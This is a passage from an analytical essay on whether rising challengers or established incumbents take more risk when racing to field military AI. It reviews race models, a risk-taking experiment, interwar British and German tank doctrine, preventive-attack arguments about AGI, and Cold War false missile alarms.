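Emery-Xu and colleagues also model different kinds of government. They expect autocracies to mind a disaster less than democracies do, partly because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. A democracy would then choose less safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. This could strengthen the case that China and Russia take more risk, but because of their form of government, not their position as challengers. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assumed that autocracies mind a disaster less, and did not measure this in technology races.

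### The missile race

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the race to build intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

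The United States was ahead but acted like a laggard because it believed it was behind. A leader that overestimates its rival can therefore have a laggard's motive for taking risks. Overestimating a rival's software is easy because progress in software is hard to observe.

The case shows that the United States built missiles quickly, but not that it skipped tests or accepted more accidents to do so. The belief that it was behind also cannot explain the whole build-up, because the American force grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, well after Washington had learned that it was not behind.

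Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first satellites to illustrate a close public race. President Eisenhower had given the American programme little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The public defeat made the United States hurry. It tried and failed to launch a satellite that December, then succeeded in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Here too, the incumbent was the state trying to catch up.

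They also argue that states take little risk when everyone knows they are far behind. Argentina and Brazil had much of the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to join a race they would probably have lost. North Korea began developing them, a difference they attribute to greater enmity. These examples fit the idea that a state far behind gives up unless it is hostile enough to its rival, although alliances, sanctions and domestic politics could explain the same decisions.

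### Should the leader pause?

In two models from 2026, the leader can even stop racing while the laggard keeps going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop AI far beyond human abilities. Each can race or pause to make its system safe. The paper assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A state that pauses can still win, but less often.

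In one possible result, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the pause gives it an opening. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, that states are fairly certain what it takes to succeed, and that the frontrunner would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. The model's formulas imply that the frontrunner pauses, even if the laggard races, once the harm from a catastrophe would about equal the value of winning. The laggard keeps racing until the harm would be about 3.7 times as great.

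If the states are exactly level, both race whenever the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm would be 1.5 times that value, a clear frontrunner would stop racing, but two level states would both continue. A challenger that closes the gap can therefore make the incumbent more reckless, though in Stafford and colleagues' model it can instead become more careful itself.

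The models also differ on distant laggards. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard with only a 1% chance of winning keeps racing unless a catastrophe would be at least about 4.1 times as bad as winning would be good, which makes it slightly harder to deter than a laggard with a 10% chance. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a distant laggard gives up. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues let only the winner cause a catastrophe, so a state that is almost certain to lose can be careless at almost no risk to itself. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can cause a disaster whenever it deploys, however small its chance of winning.

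Stafford and colleagues' assumption fits most military AI better, because a drone that misidentifies a ship can start a crisis even if the state that launched it is far behind. Roussel and colleagues' assumption fits dangers that arise only when someone completes an extremely advanced system.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In what they call the pacing strategy, the follower always develops as fast as it can, while the leader may race for a while and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

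Both firms race when the danger is low. Permanent racing becomes unstable when the danger is high, because a leader does better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of danger, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Even with the pacing strategy, a leader far ahead of safety research may keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to danger in the meantime. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

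The follower in this model races more but adds no danger until it catches up with the leader, because until then it only repeats what the leader has already done. That assumption may be reasonable if the danger comes from how powerful the most advanced AI is. But it describes weapons accidents poorly, since a military that copies a rival's system still has to learn to run it.

Competitors also have reasons to hurry other than being behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical AI companies, none ahead or behind. They develop faster than they would under a common rule, mostly because each wants to win the commercial prize. Much of the danger in a race may therefore come from the competition itself, and less from each side's position.

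### How people behave in contests

Models show what perfectly calculating states would do under certain assumptions, while experiments can test whether falling behind makes people take more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier contest experiments. Participants in those experiments often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, but the results also varied with the rules of the contest, the players' standing and whether they had won or lost before.

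Their own experiment covered 338 people in its main analysis. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

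Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, and it did not affect the other player.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. In the 90% group, a winner who played unsafely at that rate had about an even chance of losing everything.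 The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

They then looked for other patterns in the data, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. One was that players made unsafe choices more often when they were behind. In a statistical model that accounted for players' first choices, the odds of an unsafe choice after a round in which both players had been safe fell by about a quarter with each step of lead. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise identical model that left out the first choices (p = 0.113).

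The effect also depended on the player's previous choice. Among players who had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Simpler models that left out such interactions between factors showed no significant effect of position. The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

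Part of the difficulty is that the rules tie a player's position to their earlier choices. Both players started level, and one could get ahead only by choosing the unsafe option more often than the other. Winners were on average less safe than losers, but the rules guaranteed this in every pair that did not tie. A player who was behind had also been the safer of the two so far. Cautious people will therefore tend to be behind and to keep making safe choices, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. This is a reason, though hardly a conclusive one, to give more weight to the model that accounts for first choices.

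The evidence that players responded to each other is stronger. Among players who had just played safely and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move (p = 0.002). The effect was significant in all the main models that included it, but it was smaller and just missed significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. They caution that these results are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

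These results are better evidence about people under competition than about states. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, while a government's decision to field a weapon passes through engineers, officers, lawyers and budget committees over several years. All the players began with equal resources, so the experiment did not test a poorer challenger facing a richer incumbent. Players who were losing also risked nothing by gambling, whereas a losing state's weapons can still crash or kill the wrong people.

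The greatest difference between the experiment and a real race is that a player bears the whole loss from a failure, while states can share it. If a weapon failure starts a war, both countries suffer, as may others that had no part in the race. A government that ignores the harm to others has less reason to be careful than a player does. But it may also be more careful, because a war would harm it far more than losing the game would harm a player. The experiment cannot show which effect is greater.

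The experiment does suggest that a race can become dangerous without unusually reckless leaders, since players' taste for risk predicted little about their choices and their rival's behaviour predicted more. If governments react in the same way, a challenger's shortcuts could spread to the incumbent, as in the worked example of a gamble. However, the players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas governments seldom know whether a rival has skipped a test. Governments may therefore cut corners in response to shortcuts the rival never took.

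## The case that incumbents take more risk

An incumbent may gamble on military AI if it has more to defend than its armed forces can manage, or if it expects a rival to overtake it within a few years, because gambling can then seem safer than waiting. In most of the race models, the state in front can be careful because it will probably win anyway, but this assumes that it expects to stay in front with the forces it has. An incumbent also tends to have more weapons in use in more places, which gives it more chances of an accident even if its leaders are no more reckless than anyone else's.

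### Overstretch and harmful innovation

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, studies innovations that make a military worse at fighting. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*, he argues that these are more likely when a military's missions grow while its money and personnel shrink, which he calls a commitment-resource gap. A government could close the gap by giving up commitments or spending more, but both are politically costly. A new way of fighting that promises to do more with less is an attractive alternative. It can go wrong as follows:

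1. Officers who doubt that their service can do its job become more willing to listen to radical proposals.
2. They read ambiguous trial results as good news and hurry the new capability into service.
3. Money is short, so they pay for it by cutting older capabilities before they know that it works.
4. In war the new capability cannot do the job alone, and the service has lost the skills it would have fallen back on.

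An incumbent may well have more commitments than its resources can support, because a leading power acquires allies, bases and treaties over decades and tends to keep them after its economic advantage has shrunk.

### British and German tanks

Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares the armoured forces that Britain and Germany built between the world wars. Britain was both the incumbent, with an empire larger than ever, and the technology leader, having invented the tank.

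Britain's army was overstretched after the First World War. Its chief, Henry Wilson, complained in 1920 that it was "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". It had shrunk from 3.5 million men at the end of the war to about 350,000 two years later, but it had to police Ireland, India, Egypt, Palestine and Iraq. From 1925, a treaty also committed Britain to defending Germany's borders with France and Belgium. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets as if there would be no major war for ten years, and it kept this rule until 1932.

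By 1918 the British army had learned to attack with infantry, artillery and tanks working closely together, which was effective but required many men and shells. Two officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, proposed instead using fast formations made almost entirely of tanks, which would drive around the enemy's front line and destroy its headquarters and supplies. Fuller estimated that one such division would be worth at least four ordinary ones in a major war. Both men also expected tanks to allow far fewer soldiers to put down colonial revolts.

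The army's trials of mechanised forces were discouraging. In 1927 it formed an experimental mechanised force and set it against an infantry division and horse cavalry in a race for high ground. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. A year later the same division, now with some tanks and armoured cars, held the force to a stalemate. Critics pointed out that tanks often broke down and that even a small anti-tank gun could destroy them. Liddell Hart replied that the umpires overrated these guns, which were cheap to provide in the exercises because they were only flags. The army could not easily settle the argument with better trials, because a single experimental tank could cost more than a year's budget for testing tanks.

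In 1934 the army tried a mixed force of tanks, motorised infantry and artillery, which also lost. The tank corps blamed the force's commander rather than its own ideas about tanks. So the defeat strengthened the case for tanks operating alone, even though the mixed force was closer to what later worked. The armoured division Britain had designed by 1939 had one infantry battalion, and the later standard was four.

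The German army was under less strain. The 1919 peace treaty limited it to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, but its only main task was to prepare for war against Poland and France. It also expected to rearm, and from 1933 it did so on a large scale. The army rejected two radical ideas as unworkable, a small elite force to strike before the enemy mobilised and a guerrilla war against invaders. Instead it added tanks to the methods it had developed by 1918. Its armoured divisions trained with infantry, artillery and engineers, and their tanks practised retreating to draw enemy tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns.

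The British and German armies met in North Africa in 1941. Britain should have had the advantage, since it usually had more tanks, artillery and infantry, and the open desert suited its ideas. Two British attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June. A third succeeded late that year, but the British lost a great many tanks. In June 1942 the Germans won the Battle of Gazala and captured Tobruk. British tanks repeatedly charged anti-tank guns without artillery to suppress the guns or infantry to find them.

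The British recovered partly by going back to older methods. In July 1942, at the First Battle of El Alamein, they concentrated their artillery and stopped the German advance. They then spent almost two months retraining infantry, gunners and tank crews to attack together. In October they opened the Second Battle of El Alamein with the kind of barrage their army had used in 1918. They won in 12 days with about 13,000 casualties, close to what their commander, Bernard Montgomery, had forecast.

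There are other explanations besides Kuo's. By the second battle the British had about twice as many tanks as their opponents, including new American ones, and the Germans were short of fuel. These advantages probably explain much of the victory, but less of the earlier defeats, when Britain also had more equipment. A lack of money for training with tanks doesn't fully account for those defeats either, because the German army had even less experience of tanks in the 1920s. Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble*, focuses on organisational process and asks why militaries keep some peacetime innovations and soon reject others. If process matters most, money and missions may matter less than whether an organisation learns from its own trials.

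The British armed forces also made opposite mistakes in the same years. The navy valued its battleships so highly that it underestimated aircraft carriers, while the army relied too heavily on tanks. Britain's incumbency therefore cannot explain the army's gamble by itself. The difference fits Kuo's theory fairly well, because the army was consistently in the weakest position of the three services and bore almost all the real defence cuts between 1922 and 1926.

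### From lost battles to accidents

Kuo measures whether a force can carry out its missions at an acceptable cost, not whether it is safe. A military can win battles with equipment that often kills its own crews. British tank doctrine was a harmful innovation, but it did not cause the kinds of accidents or unwanted escalation that matter for military AI.

However, the same process could produce unsafe software. A service that explains away failed trials of a tank formation may also explain away failed tests of a target-recognition system. Losing a fallback could be even more serious with AI. Suppose an air-defence unit buys software to identify aircraft and pays for it by cutting half its radar operators. The software works well until an enemy jams the radar, and then it labels an airliner as a missile. Experienced operators might have noticed the mistake, but the unit has let most of them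 go and the rest have had little practice.

Tuck (2023), a strategy specialist at King's College London, draws from Kuo's work the related lesson that the more radical an innovation is, the more it can narrow a military's choices. In *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, published by War on the Rocks, Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald applied similar reasoning to the Pentagon's plans of the mid-2010s. They expected that spending on new technology could erode the US military's counterinsurgency skills.

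One of Kuo's American cases bears more directly on the risk of escalation. In the 1950s the US Army, facing budget cuts, reorganised each division into five dispersed battle groups suited to nuclear war and relied on small nuclear weapons for much of its firepower. It returned to a more flexible structure in the early 1960s. An army that has replaced soldiers and ordinary artillery with nuclear weapons has fewer ways to keep a small war from growing, so the attempt to save money could have raised the risk of escalation even if every weapon worked as designed.

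### Does wealth buy testing?

One objection is that incumbents are usually rich and can pay for test ranges, engineers and spare prototypes. But the British army was short of money even though it served a rich state. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, partly supports the objection. It finds that American procurement favours measures such as accuracy and reliability over cost per battlefield effect and speed of improvement. It treats this as a weakness and recommends faster prototyping and controlled experiments in combat, but someone worried about accidents might welcome the emphasis on reliability.

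Asking for reliability is easier than measuring it, though. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), the Pentagon does not appear to be developing the analytical tools it would need to systematically assess, let alone predict, how accurate its AI-enabled systems are. A rich military can test a missile by firing it many times, but software that may behave differently in each new setting is much harder to test, and extra money helps little if nobody has worked out what to measure.

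Wealth also gives some people a stake in good results. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that competition between the American services and misrepresentation by programme managers who want funding both lead to overconfident forecasts. It recommends independent reviews and staged investment, so that a programme has to show results before it gets more money. The British trials show why independence matters, since the tank corps had a strong interest in how the army interpreted them.

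Wealth therefore probably lowers an incumbent's failure rate on problems its testers already understand. It helps less when the failure is of a new kind, or when the people paying for the tests want the system to pass.

### Who starts wars, rising or declining powers?

An incumbent government that fears for its country's position in the world has a reason to gamble, separate from any overstretch in its military services. Political scientists have argued about this fear mainly in connection with war.

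In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep decline it cannot prevent. A state that thinks war is likely sooner or later has a reason to fight now if it sees a 60% chance of winning today but only 30% in ten years. In a world with several great powers, Copeland expects the declining state to attack only if it is much stronger than each of the others, because they may join forces against it. With only two great powers, it may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival.

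Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), attributes war to the challenger rather than the incumbent. A dominant power has little reason to fight because it has built an international order that suits it. War becomes likely when a rising state that resents this order becomes about as strong as the dominant power. If the rising state is satisfied with the order, power can change hands peacefully, as it did between Britain and the United States.

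The two theories often agree about when war is likely but disagree about who will start it. The First World War can support either theory, which makes it hard to choose between them. Germany was a rising challenger to Britain, which fits power transition theory. But it was also about to decline relative to Russia, which its leaders feared would soon be too strong to defeat, and this fits Copeland's theory.

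The same ambiguity applies to China and the United States. China has been catching up for decades, which makes the United States the declining power. However, in *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that China's growth is nearing its peak and that this could make it more aggressive. If they are right, Copeland's reasoning also applies to the challenger.

Declining powers often respond with caution. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank, and found that in at least 11 of them it cut back its commitments. Cutting back also narrows the gap between commitments and resources in Kuo's theory. The incumbents most likely to gamble are therefore declining powers that refuse to reduce their commitments.

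None of this evidence is about unsafe weapons, and starting a war is far more drastic than shortening a test programme. But the motive could be similar, because in both cases a state accepts danger now to avoid a weaker position later. Shortening a test programme also needs less political support than starting a war, so a much milder fear of decline might be enough to cause it.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

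In Copeland's theory, a declining state calculates its odds and acts on them. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that people may take even more risk than such a calculation would justify. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they already have, and many will gamble to avoid a loss.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people were asked to imagine choosing between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. The gamble was worth more on average, but 80% chose the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average.

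Suppose, for example, that a state's position in the world has a value from 0 to 100, and that the incumbent starts at 100 and the challenger at 20. Each can test a new weapon fully or rush it into service, and if both made the same choice, they would end up in the same position.

| | Full testing | Rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 60 for certain | Even chance of 100 or 20 |
| As the incumbent sees it | A certain loss of 40 | Even chance of losing nothing or 80 |
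| As the challenger sees it | A certain gain of 40 | Even chance of gaining 80 or nothing |

Both choices have an average result of 60. Prospect theory predicts that the incumbent will rush and the challenger will test. The race models tend to predict the reverse because states in those models care only about how the race ends, not where they started.

This argument depends on the reference point. A challenger may compare its position with territory or status it believes others took from it. It would then also see itself as facing a loss and be as willing to gamble as the incumbent. Unless a researcher can establish each side's reference point beforehand, prospect theory can explain whichever result occurs. Governments also decide through committees, and a preference found in individuals' questionnaire answers may weaken or strengthen in a group.

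Another of Kahneman and Tversky's results points towards caution. When the choice was between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% took the certain loss. People often give small chances of large losses more weight than the odds justify, which is also why they buy insurance. A leader who thinks seriously about a rare but disastrous AI accident might therefore delay a system even while losing ground. But Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events, so an incumbent's caution may depend on whether someone convinces its leaders, before they decide, that such an accident could happen.

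### Preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

Recent studies apply the idea of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or deny them to rivals, and what conditions would increase or reduce this temptation. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to Clark's summary in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark adds that explaining the technology's importance to policymakers could therefore increase the danger.

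Another RAND paper, which an Argentine military faculty reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, considers two situations in which an incumbent could feel this temptation. The first is when a rival seems about to win the race to AGI, and the second is when the incumbent has already built AGI and faces challenges to its new dominance. The second is the clearest case of a leader taking risks to keep its lead.

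However, much of the debate is about an attack by the state that is behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. If the United States made such a bid, China would be the saboteur. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the decisive advances took months or years. Whichever state expects to lose is therefore tempted to attack preventively, and in AI that may well be the challenger.

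Either side would find such an attack difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Leaders would also need very reliable intelligence about a rival's progress, and they would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike.

A government that cannot attack may still hurry its own programme. The most direct evidence comes from RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AGI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI would give the first state to build it an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Not all of those procedures are safety checks, and the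 participants did not face the consequences of their advice, so the exercises are only modest evidence about what a real government would do. They do suggest that fear of losing a lead can make people in the incumbent state impatient with procedure.

### Can a secure leader wait?

The fear would be weaker if being first mattered less. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that it usually matters less than commanders think, according to The Signal (2025). Militaries copy new weapons and learn to counter them so quickly that the first user's advantage disappears, as has happened with drones in Ukraine. A guest on ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* similarly argued that AI may keep progressing without a single breakthrough moment, and that a laboratory breakthrough does not mean a government has put it to use.

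If nothing a state does will change whether its lead lasts, it gains little by cutting tests. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that it could withstand a rival's success or an attack. They think an all-out race would itself endanger the country.

This patience depends on what leaders believe about their position. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States was ahead but hurried because it thought it was behind. The Pentagon also treats speed as urgent in its 2026 AI strategy. Even a secure power can be careless, as in the 1990s, when the United States had no comparable military rival but the V-22's managers skipped tests to meet a funding deadline.

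### More systems in more crises

An incumbent could have more accidents because it operates in more places, even if it were neither overstretched nor afraid. The United States has allies in Europe and Asia and keeps forces at hundreds of sites abroad, while China has very few overseas bases. The United States could therefore have the most AI accidents even if its systems were the safest.

A global military also uses its systems in more varied conditions. Software trained to recognise vehicles in a desert may do badly in a snow-covered forest or a crowded port. A challenger preparing for a war near its own borders can collect data from the places where it expects to fight. An incumbent has to prepare for many places and may not know where it will fight next. It may also encounter civilian traffic and local forces that behave in ways its software wasn't trained on. American forces were far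 from home in two of the best-known failures of automated air defence, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

Alliances also expose incumbents to risk. If an American drone misidentifies a target while helping an ally, the United States may be drawn into a dispute that began between two other countries. A challenger with few allies has fewer ways to become involved in other countries' disputes.

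Heavy use of technology also creates dependence. Andrews and Macdonald, writing in War on the Rocks, cite Jacquelyn Schneider's idea of a "capability-vulnerability paradox". Remotely controlled aircraft and long-range strikes rely on satellites and computer networks, so each new capability gives an enemy something else to jam or hack. An incumbent that has connected most of its forces has more to lose when a network fails. In a forecast that is not specifically about armed forces, RAND (2026) similarly expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of society as AI spreads through complex systems.

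Exposure explains how many accidents a military has better than it explains how much risk the military is willing to take. But exposure partly reflects that willingness, because an incumbent chooses to keep forces near potential conflicts and knows that this is dangerous. Militaries also learn by using their systems. Carrier crews became reliable through constant practice at sea, and a military that seldom uses its AI systems may discover their faults only in its first serious crisis.

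More powerful states are not always more exposed, either. Ukraine and Russia are using drones heavily in their war, and neither is the world's leading military power. China operates in fewer places than the United States, but some of them, such as the Taiwan Strait, are among the most likely to produce a war between great powers. One accident there could be worse than several in places where war is less likely.

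### Which incumbents are in danger

The exposure argument applies to any incumbent that uses AI widely around the world, but it predicts only more accidents. The arguments from overstretch and fear predict a greater willingness to take risks, but they apply to fewer states. An incumbent has the most reason to take risks when its missions are growing, its means are shrinking and its leaders expect to lose their position. A rich incumbent with stable commitments and a lead it trusts has much less reason to do so. These arguments also largely don't apply to an incumbent that gives up some commitments as it declines.

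The United States only partly fits Kuo's theory, which requires shrinking resources as well as growing missions. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours fewer alliances, argues that American commitments have left the country overextended. China's military growth also makes those commitments harder to meet, even if Washington makes no new ones. But the American defence budget has not collapsed as the British army's did after 1918. In George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), Kuo called the subject particularly important now because militaries everywhere are grappling with emerging technologies, which is a reason for concern about challengers too.

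National averages can also hide strain in one part of a military, as they would have in Britain, where the army bore most of the cuts. An American service could come under similar strain if its missions grew while its share of the budget fell. The warning sign would be a plan to pay for AI by retiring the crews, analysts or older weapons the service would need if the software failed.

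## The case that nuclear insecurity matters more than rank

Fear of losing can push both incumbents and challengers to take risks, so what a state fears may matter more than its rank. Michael Horowitz makes this argument about nuclear forces, where a software failure could do the most harm, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The surer a state is of its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack), he argues, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear operations in dangerous ways. A state that is sure it can retaliate doesn't have to react to a warning within minutes.

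A few years earlier, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had already argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a government will accept more dangerous kinds of automation if it doubts that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. They were thinking mostly of older software that follows rules a programmer wrote. They thought machine learning was too easy to fool for nuclear work, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it late.

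### From fear to automation

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival gets better at finding and destroying a state's nuclear weapons. AI could help by combining data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines.
2. The state fears a disarming strike, which would destroy its weapons, or a decapitating strike, which would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.
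3. It concludes that it must decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles land.
4. To save time, it automates its warning system, plans to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or gives junior commanders the authority to launch.
5. Each of these measures leaves fewer people, or less time, to notice that a warning is false.

New weapons can also shorten the time leaders have to decide. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond. Hypersonic missiles that steer around radars could cut this to less than ten minutes.

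An example with invented numbers shows why the lost minutes matter. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of the system's alarms will be real. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait, since the alarm is probably false. The alarm is just as likely to be false for a state that could lose all its missiles in ten minutes, but if that state waits and the alarm is real, it may lose its only means of retaliating.

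If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred per day, an alarm from the same system is about 91% likely to be real. A false alarm is then much harder to dismiss, even though the system is no more accurate than before.

States therefore have to decide whether they fear a false alarm or a missed attack more. Horowitz and colleagues reported that American officials worried mainly about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack because they doubted their early-warning systems and saw American weapons improving.

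A disarming strike might be much harder than frightened leaders assume. Horowitz points out that a mobile launcher can drive away after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives. Tracking submarines across an ocean would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and underwater communications. But the argument depends on what leaders believe, so an unfounded fear could have the same effect as a justified one.

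### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

The danger of automation also depends on how much people trust it. Horowitz expects this trust to pass through three stages as a technology matures.

In the first stage, people are overconfident because the technology is new and impressive. Automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output over better evidence or one's own sound judgment, is most dangerous at this stage. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a simulated system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Army investigators found that automation bias contributed when American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although the crews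 had the final say on firing.

In the second stage, accidents and disappointments make people trust the technology less than they should. Psychologists have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available. In a nuclear crisis, such distrust could lead an officer to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

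The third stage is calibration, when people's trust in the technology matches how well it works. Training can help people reach this stage sooner. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were especially prone to overconfidence.

If an insecure state feels unable to wait, it is more likely to adopt AI during the first stage, when its officers know least about how the software fails. The theory would then predict that such a state is both more willing to take risks and less skilled at managing them.

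But not every technology goes through these stages, and nuclear warning software may never reach the third. Nobody has data from a real large-scale nuclear attack with which to train or test it. Years without a false alarm would not show that the software would recognise an attack. Horowitz and colleagues worry that good performance in peacetime could give leaders a false sense of security.

### Do autocrats want automation?

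Horowitz also thinks autocracies may accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces. An autocrat often has reason to fear his own officers, who might refuse a launch order or turn their weapons on him. Automation would let him depend on fewer people and keep launch decisions closer to himself. His motive in this argument is to stay in power, whereas some race models assume that autocracies mind a disaster less.

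AI Frontiers argues the opposite. Autocrats are even less willing than elected leaders to hand over important decisions, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a nuclear launch.

The two arguments concern different kinds of automation. An autocrat may welcome a machine that carries out his orders without relying on possibly disloyal officers, but refuse one that could launch nuclear weapons without his order. Even the first kind is dangerous, because it also removes officers who might question a mistaken order.

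### The American false alarms

The Cold War offers a partial test, because both superpowers used computers to warn of missile attacks and both received false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400.

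The attack was a simulation, meant for testing NORAD's computers, that had got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A memo to President Carter titled *False Alarm* explained that the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers cancelled the alert because the satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack.

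Three more false alarms occurred on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and a fault changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, commanders received reports of two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown, traced all three alarms to one component of the NORAD computer. After 3 June, engineers changed the program to detect the error, but it did not immediately detect a similar one three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, which NORAD could not get to fail again in tests.

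In one of these incidents, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, who said the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. In a second call, the assistant said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980.

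Brown warned Carter that another false alarm was possible but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan was less confident and argued that the alarms could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, thought the safeguards had weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include an option to launch missiles while under attack.

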